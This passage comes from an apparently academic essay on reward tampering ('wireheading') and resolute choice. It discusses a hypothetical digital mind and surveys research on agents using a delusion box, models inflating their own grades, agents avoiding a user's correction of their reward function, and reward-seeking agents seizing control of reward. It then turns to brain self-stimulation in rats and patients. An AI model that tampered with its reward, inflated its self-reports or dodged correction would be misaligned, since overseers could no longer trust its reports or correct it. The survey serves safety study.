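Thoma suggests that much of the puzzle comes from treating an agent's preferences as the standard for judging its choices. A person's preferences are supposed to reflect what she cares about, but they may do this badly for a while. The television viewer may care more throughout about finishing her work than about watching a second episode. In that case she should stop because stopping best serves her concerns, and we don't need a special theory of resolve to explain why.

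Thoma thinks the arguments for resolve fail if the agent's underlying concerns really do change. The earlier preference is also not always the better guide. Thoma cites the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed decision not to have an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her later preference may more accurately reflect what she cares about.

Thoma does allow that resolve may help in one special case, when an agent's concerns do not settle which of two preferences it should have. If the agent keeps switching between them, it may end up with an outcome that is worse by both, such as watching no television at all. So it has a reason to pick one of the permissible preferences and stick to it.

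For the digital mind, it therefore matters whether the reward signal changes its endorsed goals or only masks them temporarily. If the mind still cares most about biology, a lapse would be a mistake even by the standards it will hold next year. If the signal has changed what it cares about, then on Thoma's view it no longer has an instrumental reason to abstain.

Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, is more favourable to resolute choice. If a rational agent can be resolute, spending resources to remove or penalise its other options may be "needlessly roundabout", and precommitment may serve only to compensate for irrational irresoluteness. Andreou also points out that suitable devices can be hard to identify or obtain, and that people who procrastinate may put off setting one up. An agent that expects to need external binding could delay asking for it in the same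 way.

### A much stronger temptation

In the table, the later self loses only 1 by abstaining. Suppose a lapse were worth 100 to it instead of 6, with the other values unchanged.

McClennen's condition still holds because it compares abstaining only with the lock, and both selves still prefer abstaining, by 10 to 8 and by 5 to 4. Gauthier's procedure also gives the same answer as before. Neither result depends on the value of the lapse, so both would still support abstaining if the lapse were worth a million.

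This is hard to accept as an account of a fair bargain between two selves. Utility scales are arbitrary, so 100 means something only in relation to the later self's other values. A gamble brings out the difference. Suppose the later self could swap abstaining for a gamble between a lapse and the lock. When a lapse is worth 6, it will want at least an even chance of one:

1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 4 = 5

When a lapse is worth 100, a chance of 1 in 96 is enough:

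1/96 × 100 + 95/96 × 4 = 5

The later self would now risk the lock for roughly a 1 per cent chance of lapsing. It still does better by abstaining than under the lock, but the gain is tiny compared with what it gives up.

Greene's rule does respond to the change. A plan to lapse is now worth 4q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 96q. This is less than 4 + q only if q is more than 96/97, or about 0.99, so the later self should abstain only if the earlier self was almost certain to predict its choice correctly. If the predictor is merely good, the small chance of finding the control open by mistake is worth more than all the benefits of being predictable.

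Bratman's condition depends on how long the new preference lasts, and a strong temptation may pass as completely as a weak one. If the agent's old values return, the agent will regret the lapse, however attractive it once was. Thoma's view similarly allows that a very strong preference can still misrepresent what an agent cares about. But if a lapse is worth 100 because the agent's concerns have permanently changed, neither view gives the agent a reason to abstain.

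Holton's defence still applies in principle, since an agent that doesn't reopen the question never compares 100 with 5. In practice, a stronger desire is likely to make the question harder to leave closed. A surprise would also weaken the case for resolve. If the digital mind made its plan expecting a lapse to be worth 6 and then finds that it is worth 100, events have not unfolded as it expected, and McClennen's own account no longer clearly supports continuing with the plan.

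These defences concern what the later self has reason to do, but the earlier self also has to predict what the later self will do. If it expects a temptation worth 100 to overwhelm the later self's will, it faces the case that McClennen set aside, and the lock, worth 8, is better than a lapse, worth 3.

### An agent without its store of commitments

Resolve also requires an agent to keep track of what it planned. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, studied a language-model agent that relied on outside software for this while playing interactive games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model could propose goals, hypotheses and actions, while ordinary code checked the proposals and kept records. The code also turned the agent's commitments into a plan, which the model used when choosing actions. Arjmandi could switch off this external store of commitments and leave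 the other parts running.

A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target. The agent's abandonment score was 0.00 with the store on, meaning it never abandoned the plan on a step the software could score, and 1.00 with the store off. A separate score for taking the planned action on the wrong object stayed at 0.00.

The sample was very small. Arjmandi ran this comparison on one game, with three runs in each condition, and the abandonment score was defined for only two of the three runs without the store. The agent completed no levels in any of the project's 52 runs, so there is no evidence that following the plans helped it play well.

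The word "abandonment" also makes the result sound more like a failure of resolve than it was. When the store was off, the software still computed the plan the full system would have followed, but didn't show it to the model. The model departed from a plan it had never seen, and nothing in the experiment gave it an incentive to do so. A better test of resolve would show the model the plan, give it a strong incentive to deviate, and check whether it still complied.

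## How reward machinery departs from endorsed goals

An ideally rational mind with fixed goals would never turn up its own reward signal, so the danger is that something will change its goals. For the digital mind, the most likely cause of such a change is the reward machinery itself, which strengthens whatever behaviour came just before a high signal, whether or not the mind approves of the result.

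### A planner and its habits

We can think of the mind as having two parts. One is a planner, which predicts the outcome of each course of action and judges it by the mind's endorsed goals. If the goal is to solve the biology problem, the planner gives a high score to an afternoon of research and a score of zero to an afternoon with the signal turned up. The other part consists of learned habits and valuations. A valuation is a quick estimate of how good an activity is, based on the rewards that followed it in the past.

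The two parts usually agree, because the engineers designed the signal to rise when research goes well. They can conflict when the signal rises for some other reason.

Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that the human brain has something like a reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. In this picture, it works alongside large-scale learning algorithms, such as those in the cortex. Programmers who built an artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the same principles would have to write their own reward function. Byrnes expects that if they wrote the wrong one, the AGI would be callously indifferent to human welfare.

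Byrnes also holds that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. This complicates the two-part model, because endorsed goals then come from reward too. The digital mind may care about biology only because research raised its signal during training. Its endorsed goals would then come from past rewards and the mind's later reflection on them, while its habits keep changing with every new reward.

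### How one exposure can start a habit

A standard learning rule moves the valuation V of an activity part of the way towards the reward r that has just followed it:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Suppose the learning rate α, which is between 0 and 1, is 0.1. Research usually brings the digital mind a reward of 0.6, so its valuation of research has settled at 0.6. It has never touched the control, and its valuation of opening the control is 0.

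Now the engineers ask the mind to run a diagnostic, which involves opening the control and briefly sending the signal to its maximum of 10. The planner agrees, because a reliable signal will help the research. It has no interest in the reward. But the learning rule takes the reward of 10 and sets the new valuation of opening the control to

0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1

After a single diagnostic, the mind's learned valuations rank opening the control above doing research.

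The planner agreed to the diagnostic but not to this change. It could not have stopped the change by disapproving of it, because the rule uses only the reward, the old valuation and a record of what the mind was doing, not its reasons for doing it.

Behaviour need not change immediately. Suppose the planner scores research at 1 and opening the control at 0, and the mind chooses the action with the higher sum of planner's score and learned valuation. It still chooses research, which totals 1.6 against 1 for opening the control. A second diagnostic raises the learned valuation of opening the control to 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, so the mind now opens it, although the planner's scores haven't changed.

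The outcome depends on how high the control can raise the signal. If it could raise the signal only to 1, the mind could never value it above 1 and would prefer research however many diagnostics it ran.

In this version, the mind does something that its planner judges worse. That is weakness of will, which an ideally rational agent does not have. But habits can also change the planner's judgment. A planner can't follow every plan to its end, so it may use learned valuations to score the situations where it stops looking ahead, much as a chess program scores a position without playing out the game. Once the valuation of an open control has risen, the planner may come to favor opening it. The mind may treat the valuation as an estimate of how well its research will go, in which case it has made a mistake that evidence could correct. But if it treats the valuation as part of what it wants, its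 goals have changed, and it may open the control without being irrational in the thin sense.

### Whether training makes an agent want reward

The diagnostic example does not assume that the mind ever wanted reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that trained agents do not in general pursue reward, though many writers on reinforcement learning describe them as if they did. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose reward over other things. For example, it would choose the reward of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

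Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Someone who goes out for pizza is usually thinking about friends, the way to the shop and the slice on the plate, so the reward strengthens those thoughts. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought instead and made them slightly more of a reward optimiser.

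A trainer might reward a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. These rewards strengthen the robot's thoughts about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press it again, and that a robot with that habit would leave rubbish on the floor, so it leaves the button alone. This is the argument for goal-content integrity applied to a learning system, and it depends on the same kind of foresight.

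Turner argues that training need not produce agents that optimise for reward, even though it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people do not mainly pursue that. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for agents that head for red objects. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent explores everything. Without that exploration, an agent may never learn to seek the highest reward, just as a person who never tries cocaine is not drawn to it by how rewarding it would have been.

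Turner accepts that an agent which hit the button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. This helps only if the agent also recognises whenever it would be training itself. The digital mind knows what the control does, but it could still agree to the diagnostic without realising it is a training session.

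The argument is narrower than its title suggests. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits it to model-free policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to reward and do not plan with a model of the world. One reply in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, objects that the claim fails even for these methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces an inner algorithm that does its own learning. Such an algorithm could seek reward even if the outer training process only reinforces behaviour. In 2025 Turner also conceded that language models may think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, because they have already learned from a great deal of text, and that training may well strengthen those thoughts.

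*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* is more pessimistic about agents that use reward as evidence of their goal. People might send such an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong, because a reward arrived every time the world was satisfactory. It then has a reason to take control of its own reward.

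These positions are partly about different agents. Turner's robot does not consider what its reward stands for, while the other agent treats this as its central question. The two-part model assumes only that reward strengthens what came before it, which is also the premise of Turner's argument, so it does not require either position to be right in general.

### The delusion box

Even a planner that is fully in charge and has secured its utility function against every edit may still wirehead if the function takes its input from something the planner can change. The theorem about realistic agents covers only edits to the utility function or policy, and Everitt and colleagues note that it does not rule out an agent altering what it perceives.

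*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, models this with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a program, which the box applies to the world's output before the agent observes it. The initial program leaves that output unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that produces any observation.

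An agent that maximises reward has an obvious use for the box, because its reward is part of what it observes. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that the box exists, and it expects an average reward of r per step, out of a maximum of 1, if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Ignoring it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

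p > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work brings 0.6, this happens when the agent is more than about 71 per cent sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau expect it to become that sure by exploring.

A goal-seeking agent can choose to use the box on much weaker evidence. Its utility depends on observing that it has reached its goal, and the value of success halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the observations with the box takes three, the box is the better choice whenever its probability is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. An agent that wants to predict its observations will also use the box, since it can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge consistently avoids the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from made-up observations.

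Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent to a drug user, except that the agent only has to falsify its reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like human users, because they have to replace what they see and so blind themselves.

Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's code as well. A reward-maximising agent that already gets the maximum from the box can lose reward only if something changes its code. In the simple case they analyse, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Such an agent would protect its utility function as carefully as Omohundro predicted, but this would preserve its wireheading. Ring and Orseau also point out that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its utility function only if it can prove that the change is an improvement,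 would not keep an agent away from the box.

### Utility based on a model of the world

Hibbard proposes to fix this by changing what the utility function measures. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy there, not whether he is receiving pleasant sights and sounds. Watching a film doesn't confuse him either, because he knows that what he sees on the screen is made up.

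One of Hibbard's worked examples can be pictured as a switch. The switch stays in the same position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it will be right on three steps out of four and will have to guess on the other, so its average score is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 0.875

The agent can also replace its view of the switch with any picture it chooses. It doesn't, because its utility depends on the switch position its model infers. Without a real view of the switch it could only guess, and its average score would fall to 0.5. If its utility depended on what it saw, it could make the picture match its prediction and score 1 every time. In another example, the agent never sees the variable it cares about and has to infer it from two others. Replacing its observations would also make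 those estimates worse.

Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples, not a general proof. They depend on the world being somewhat unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would have no particular reason to keep its senses clear. The designers also have to describe what they want before the agent has learned its model. They might specify that a man called John Smith should be healthy, in which case the agent must find something in its model that fits the description, and the design fails if nothing does.

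The agent's model may be inaccurate, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that such an agent will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The digital mind's planner already evaluates outcomes roughly as Hibbard recommends. Its goal is to solve the problem in the world as the planner models it, and a higher signal would not change its estimate of whether the problem is solved. But the learning rule that shapes the mind's habits responds to the signal itself, so a model-based utility function in the planner would not have stopped the diagnostic from raising the valuation of the control.

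### Tampering with the rule or with its input

In Everitt and colleagues' grid world of rocks and diamonds, the agent can tamper with its reward function (the rule that computes its reward) by stepping on tiles, or with the rule's input by covering its camera.

One remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent judge the future by its current reward function, much as a realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function. The agent then gains nothing by installing a function that gives higher rewards.

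This leaves open how the agent predicts its own later actions. In one version of the grid world, the initial function rewards rocks by mistake, and the user will correct it to reward diamonds if the agent walks past. An agent that foresees how a new function would change its behaviour avoids both the user and the tiles, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent with another design plans as though its current function will govern all its later choices. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the tiles, so the user corrects its function along the way and it collects diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

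Both designs need further assumptions. For example, if others can see the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that looks ahead may also change it to see how the user reacts, if that reaction would reveal something useful about the world.

In another approach, the agent works out which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. In the grid world, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds regardless of how the tiles are set. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

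None of this prevents an agent from tampering with the input. When the agent covers its camera with fake diamonds, the current rule stays unchanged and counts the fakes as real. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is a reward function based on everything the agent has done and observed. In the camera example, such a function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks to the right and stops. This proves that a suitable function exists, but anyone who could write it could have programmed the route directly.

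The more practical remedy follows Hibbard and calculates reward from the agent's beliefs. This works only if those beliefs are interpreted correctly. Suppose the agent records its confidence in two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and further training changes its encoding so that the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old encoding would now encourage the opposite behaviour, although neither the world nor the agent's opinion of it has changed. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its current representation of the world, or to update the reward function to match the new one.

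These remedies change what an agent has reason to do, so a planner built to follow them would not choose to corrupt its rule or its camera. But the digital mind did not choose to change its valuations when it ran the diagnostic, and a remedy that works through an agent's choices can't undo the effect of a reward the agent has already received.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting prove, under three assumptions, that a reward maximiser will tamper whenever it can. The first is that a tampering action always yields the maximum observed reward of 1. The second is that actions aimed at the task affect what the agent observes only by changing the world, and yield at most r, which is less than 1. The third is that the tampering action is available in every state. Tampering is then better than acting on the task by at least 1 − r, however patient the agent is.

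The result depends on each assumption. If the agent could do the task perfectly, r would be 1 and tampering would have no advantage. If each act of tampering reduced the reward by c, always tampering would earn 1 − c per step and always working would earn at most r. Working could then earn more once c exceeded 1 − r. For an agent that earns 0.6 per step by working, the penalty would have to exceed 0.4.

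Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. The control condition also used an outside measure of accuracy, and the model gave no grade.

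The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same self-grading prompt, so a difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 with the link and 0.55 without it, so the link accounts for about 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with a reference and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

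Inflation was smaller where the right answer was clear. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, it was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that when a task is ambiguous, the certain reward from a high grade looks better by comparison.

The training method helps explain why accuracy suffered. Each update adjusted the model's answer and its grade together, so in the selfgrade condition a poor summary with a top grade received as much reinforcement as a good one with the same grade. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, but Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can wirehead without giving up the task altogether.

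Both models are small, and giving oneself a high grade is about the simplest kind of tampering. Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### A button that resets every need

In the two-part model, a low ceiling on the signal was enough to keep the mind at work. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a ceiling protects an actual learning system. The agents moved around small grid worlds. In the main task, DoorKey, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Success earned a reward of up to 1, with less for slower solutions.

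The agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step, and the matching activity reduced it. Metoyer defined the total drive D as the sum of the squares of the needs, so it began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent received a reward equal to the fall in D, or a penalty equal to its rise. Over a whole episode these amounts cancel except for the first and last values of D:

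total reward from needs = D at the start − D at the end ≤ 0.75

The same ceiling holds with discounting. In some runs, Metoyer turned an otherwise useless action into a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start of an episode gave an immediate reward of 0.75. Later presses only recovered what the agent had lost as its needs grew back.

An agent that never solves the task can therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that pressing once or twice and solving the task earned at least 1.46 after discounting in every layout. The best policy uses the button a little and still solves the task.

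With the button, agents learned to solve DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 runs from the same random starting points without it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. In one DoorKey setting, agents with no reward for needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding that reward raised the figure to 20 of 20 without the button but lowered it to 1 of 20 with the button.

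Metoyer cautions against picturing these agents as pressing the button compulsively. An agent that chose at random among its seven actions would press on about 14 per cent of steps. Across the four DoorKey settings, the trained agents typically pressed on between 6 and 27 per cent, and in two settings they pressed less often than chance. Their choices remained close to random overall. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Metoyer's interpretation is that the agents failed to learn the task and adjusted how often they pressed to how fast their needs grew, rather than simply learning to tamper.

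Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts almost at random will press the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects nearly all the available reward before it has learned anything. The trained agents received 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward from their needs. Frequent small rewards from the button may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Of the 80 runs, 79 reached the goal at least once during training, but 77 of those ended in failure, and only 7 of the 77 had first partly learned the task.

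Some agents without a button also developed a bad habit of repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. In DoorKey, this happened in 18 of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/30 per step, but in none when they grew by 1/160. The habit was a poor strategy even in terms of reward, because it kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, only one of 80 runs still showed the habit at the end of training, and the agent in that run solved the task anyway.

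None of these agents had a planner or an endorsed goal, so they did not fail from lack of resolve. Their failure still makes the digital mind's position look less safe. A planner might correctly calculate that pressing a button once is harmless, or even slightly useful, and still be wrong about how free access to the button will change its habits. Metoyer found that in a simplified version of DoorKey, at the slower rate of growth, the best use of the button was worth only 0.012 more than never pressing it. Despite this tiny incentive to tamper, access to the button kept nearly every agent from learning the task.

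Metoyer then charged the agents for each press, using the slower rate of growth and 20 runs at each price:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing (median) | Runs that pressed at least once per episode | Episode length in steps (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 20 of 20 | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 19 of 20 | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 7 of 20 | 35 |
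| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0 of 20 | 22 |

In the simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. A penalty of 0.01 barely helped the agents, while a penalty of 0.1 let every run succeed, although learning was slower than without a button. Metoyer had predicted that at 0.1 most agents would still press the button and only 3 of 20 would solve the task. The experiments used a single learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout, and no run tested a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, so the level at which the agents recover could be anywhere in that range.

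## Self-stimulation and commitment devices in animals and people

Unlike Metoyer's agents, people have endorsed goals that such a button could draw them away from. At least one patient has had a dial that controlled a rewarding signal in her brain. Many more people have tried to bind themselves against ordinary temptations, such as smoking or spending their savings.

### Rats with a pedal

The experiments that gave wireheading its name began with a misplaced electrode. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, describes how the psychologist James Olds, who had little experience with brains, learned to implant electrodes in rats from Peter Milner at a laboratory in Montreal. Olds aimed for the midbrain but put his first electrode much too far forward. He let the rat move freely on a table top, switched on the current from time to time, and noticed that the rat kept returning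 to wherever it had been when he did so. If he picked a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one. Milner then built a box in which rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a bar, and the two published their results in 1954.

The rats' interest depended on the current. When Olds turned it off, one rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, according to his own account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*.

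Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that later rats pressed a pedal about five times an hour or less when it did nothing, at least 200 times an hour when it stimulated a rewarding site, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the most effective sites. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. At other sites, the rats seemed to have had enough after a while. One rat pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but still only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

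Olds also had rats run a maze to reach the pedal, in case a small box might simply provoke compulsive pressing. Their average time on the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four. They had not yet received any stimulation on those mornings, so they must have remembered the stimulation at the end of the maze. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats tolerated more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for food.

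Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, made 16 rats choose between water and brain stimulation. The rats could get water for only half an hour a day, during which one lever delivered water and another delivered stimulation. After four days of this and a two-week rest, the researchers repeated the test with food. Eight rats almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept drinking and eating.

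The rats apparently passed up food because they were busy working for something they found more rewarding, not because the stimulation made them feel full. Rossi and Stutz tested this by disconnecting the stimulation lever and delivering the current themselves, in the pattern of each rat's earlier lever presses. The rats did not work significantly less for food or water.

The rats that neglected food and water had pressed faster for stimulation even before it competed with those needs, and nearly all of them had electrodes in the same bundle of nerve fibres. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the reward's strength from that of the electrodes' location. Still, half the rats looked after themselves despite having free access to stimulation that they would work for. This fits the two-part model, in which a control that could raise the signal only a little would never have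 outcompeted research.

### A patient who asked for limits

Unlike a rat, a person can say whether she approves of what she is doing. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, which doctors had implanted to treat chronic pain. She controlled the strength of the stimulation with a dial.

She soon noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, especially when she kept the device at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the paper's account of what followed. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family commitments. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat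 and often tampered with the device to make it stronger. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

She sometimes begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but after a short break she always demanded it back. According to Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button*, a later retelling of the case, she asked her family, who took the device away and then gave in.

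Her requests are the best evidence that her reward system had diverged from the goals she endorsed, because they show that she herself disapproved, at least some of the time, of how she spent her days. Like a sophisticated chooser, she asked for outside help because she expected to give in without it. But unlike Ulysses' ropes, this help did not bind her, because she could end it by demanding the device.

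It is hard to generalise from one patient, and she was far from ideally rational. Portenoy and colleagues found that her verbal abilities deteriorated during stimulation, so the device may have impaired her reasoning as well as tempting her. Chemical Mind adds that she had a history of alcohol abuse, which may have made her more vulnerable. It also reports that her pain had returned within months while her use of the device kept growing, which makes pain relief a less likely explanation for her behaviour.

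### Settings that raise mood

Clinicians usually choose the settings for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes, and patients sometimes like a setting that their clinicians would not leave in place. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients* reports interviews with 18 patients. Seven had experienced hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy, for about two days after a change of settings. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, although two found it a bit too much.

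*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a 33-year-old man receiving stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who asked for a higher voltage because it made him happier. His neurologist refused because a lower voltage was enough to treat his symptoms.

Unlike Portenoy's patient, this man did not ask anyone to protect him from the higher setting, and on reflection he may have endorsed being happier. The neurologist's refusal shows that doctor and patient had different aims, which is weaker evidence of a conflict within the patient than such a request would be.

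*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. With stimulation, he could move well, but he was manic, had run up serious debts and was not competent to make decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator to restore his judgement, he became bedridden. They asked him to choose while he was competent, and he chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital. The doctors followed this choice, much as Ulysses' crew followed the orders he gave before he heard the Sirens. But the patient chose the altered state, which shows that a mind thinking clearly about a future change in itself will not always want to prevent it.

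Stimulation can also produce new urges without obviously making someone happier. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after his operation, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the stimulation.

### Wanting and liking

Portenoy's patient does not seem to have enjoyed the stimulation very much. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge told Chemical Mind that nobody would sign up for such an electrode based on her description, and that there is therefore a large gap between the experience and her desire to repeat it. The two patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report from the early 1960s, also stimulated themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure.

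Berridge's explanation is that brains handle wanting and liking separately. Liking is the pleasure of a reward when it arrives. Wanting, in Berridge's sense, is a pull towards a reward or anything that signals it, and a person may be unaware of this pull. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that the chemical messenger dopamine drives wanting but not liking.

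The early experiments measured liking by facial expression. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, as human infants do. Berridge and others destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in certain parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate or drank voluntarily and pursued no other reward, but they still showed the normal signs of liking a sweet solution when researchers put it into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without appearing to like it any better. Similarly, patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

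Robinson and Berridge use this distinction to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it. This change, called sensitisation, can last for years after the person stops using the drug. It makes people want the drug more without liking it more. In one study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

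Medication can have a similar effect on people who have never abused drugs. Up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients take far more of another dopamine medication than prescribed, even though they don't like it more than other patients do.

People may not notice that they are drawn to a drug. In an experiment Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often. A mind that relied on introspection to detect changes in its motives could miss a change like this.

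### Rats that seek out pain

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made rats want targets that the researchers chose. They used laser light to activate neurons in a rat's amygdala, a region that helps give things motivational importance, whenever the rat encountered a particular object. Depending on what they paired with the laser, a rat would pursue only sugar, only cocaine, or a metal rod that gave it painful shocks.

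Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, looked for the neurons responsible. Control rats touched the rod a few times, tried to bury it and then stayed away, averaging fewer than 2 shocks a day over three days. Rats in which the laser activated neurons with one type of dopamine receptor averaged about 14. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, these rats climbed over it to reach the rod and got shocked about ten times per 20-minute session, compared with 1.4 times for the controls.

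The rats might have put up with the shocks because the laser was very pleasant. To test this, Nguyen and Berridge let them earn the laser without shocks. Of the 16 rats they compared, 12 worked for it and four did not. Those four had still averaged 13.8 shocks a day from the rod, against 17.1 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a comparison with only four rats in one group could easily miss a real one. The laser's own appeal may therefore account for some of the attraction to the rod, but it can't explain why these four rats kept returning.

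The attraction also depended on the laser. When the researchers turned it off on the fourth day, the rats averaged only about 2 shocks, and when they turned it on again the next day, the average returned to 11.5. Sensitisation to drugs lasts much longer, so removing the source of an attraction may end it quickly in one case and barely weaken it in another.

### A pull that takes over choice

These findings are relevant to an ideally rational agent only if wanting can change what the agent judges best, rather than merely making it act against its judgement.

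Robinson and Berridge argue against treating addiction as a set of automatic habits, because people with addictions often have to solve new problems every day, such as finding money, locating a seller and negotiating a purchase. In the two-part model, the planner works out how to get the drug, so their wanting does not simply bypass it. Robinson and Berridge call the result a motivational compulsion, which "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". People can sometimes resist this compulsion, and they still respond to incentives, unlike someone being blown along by a strong wind.

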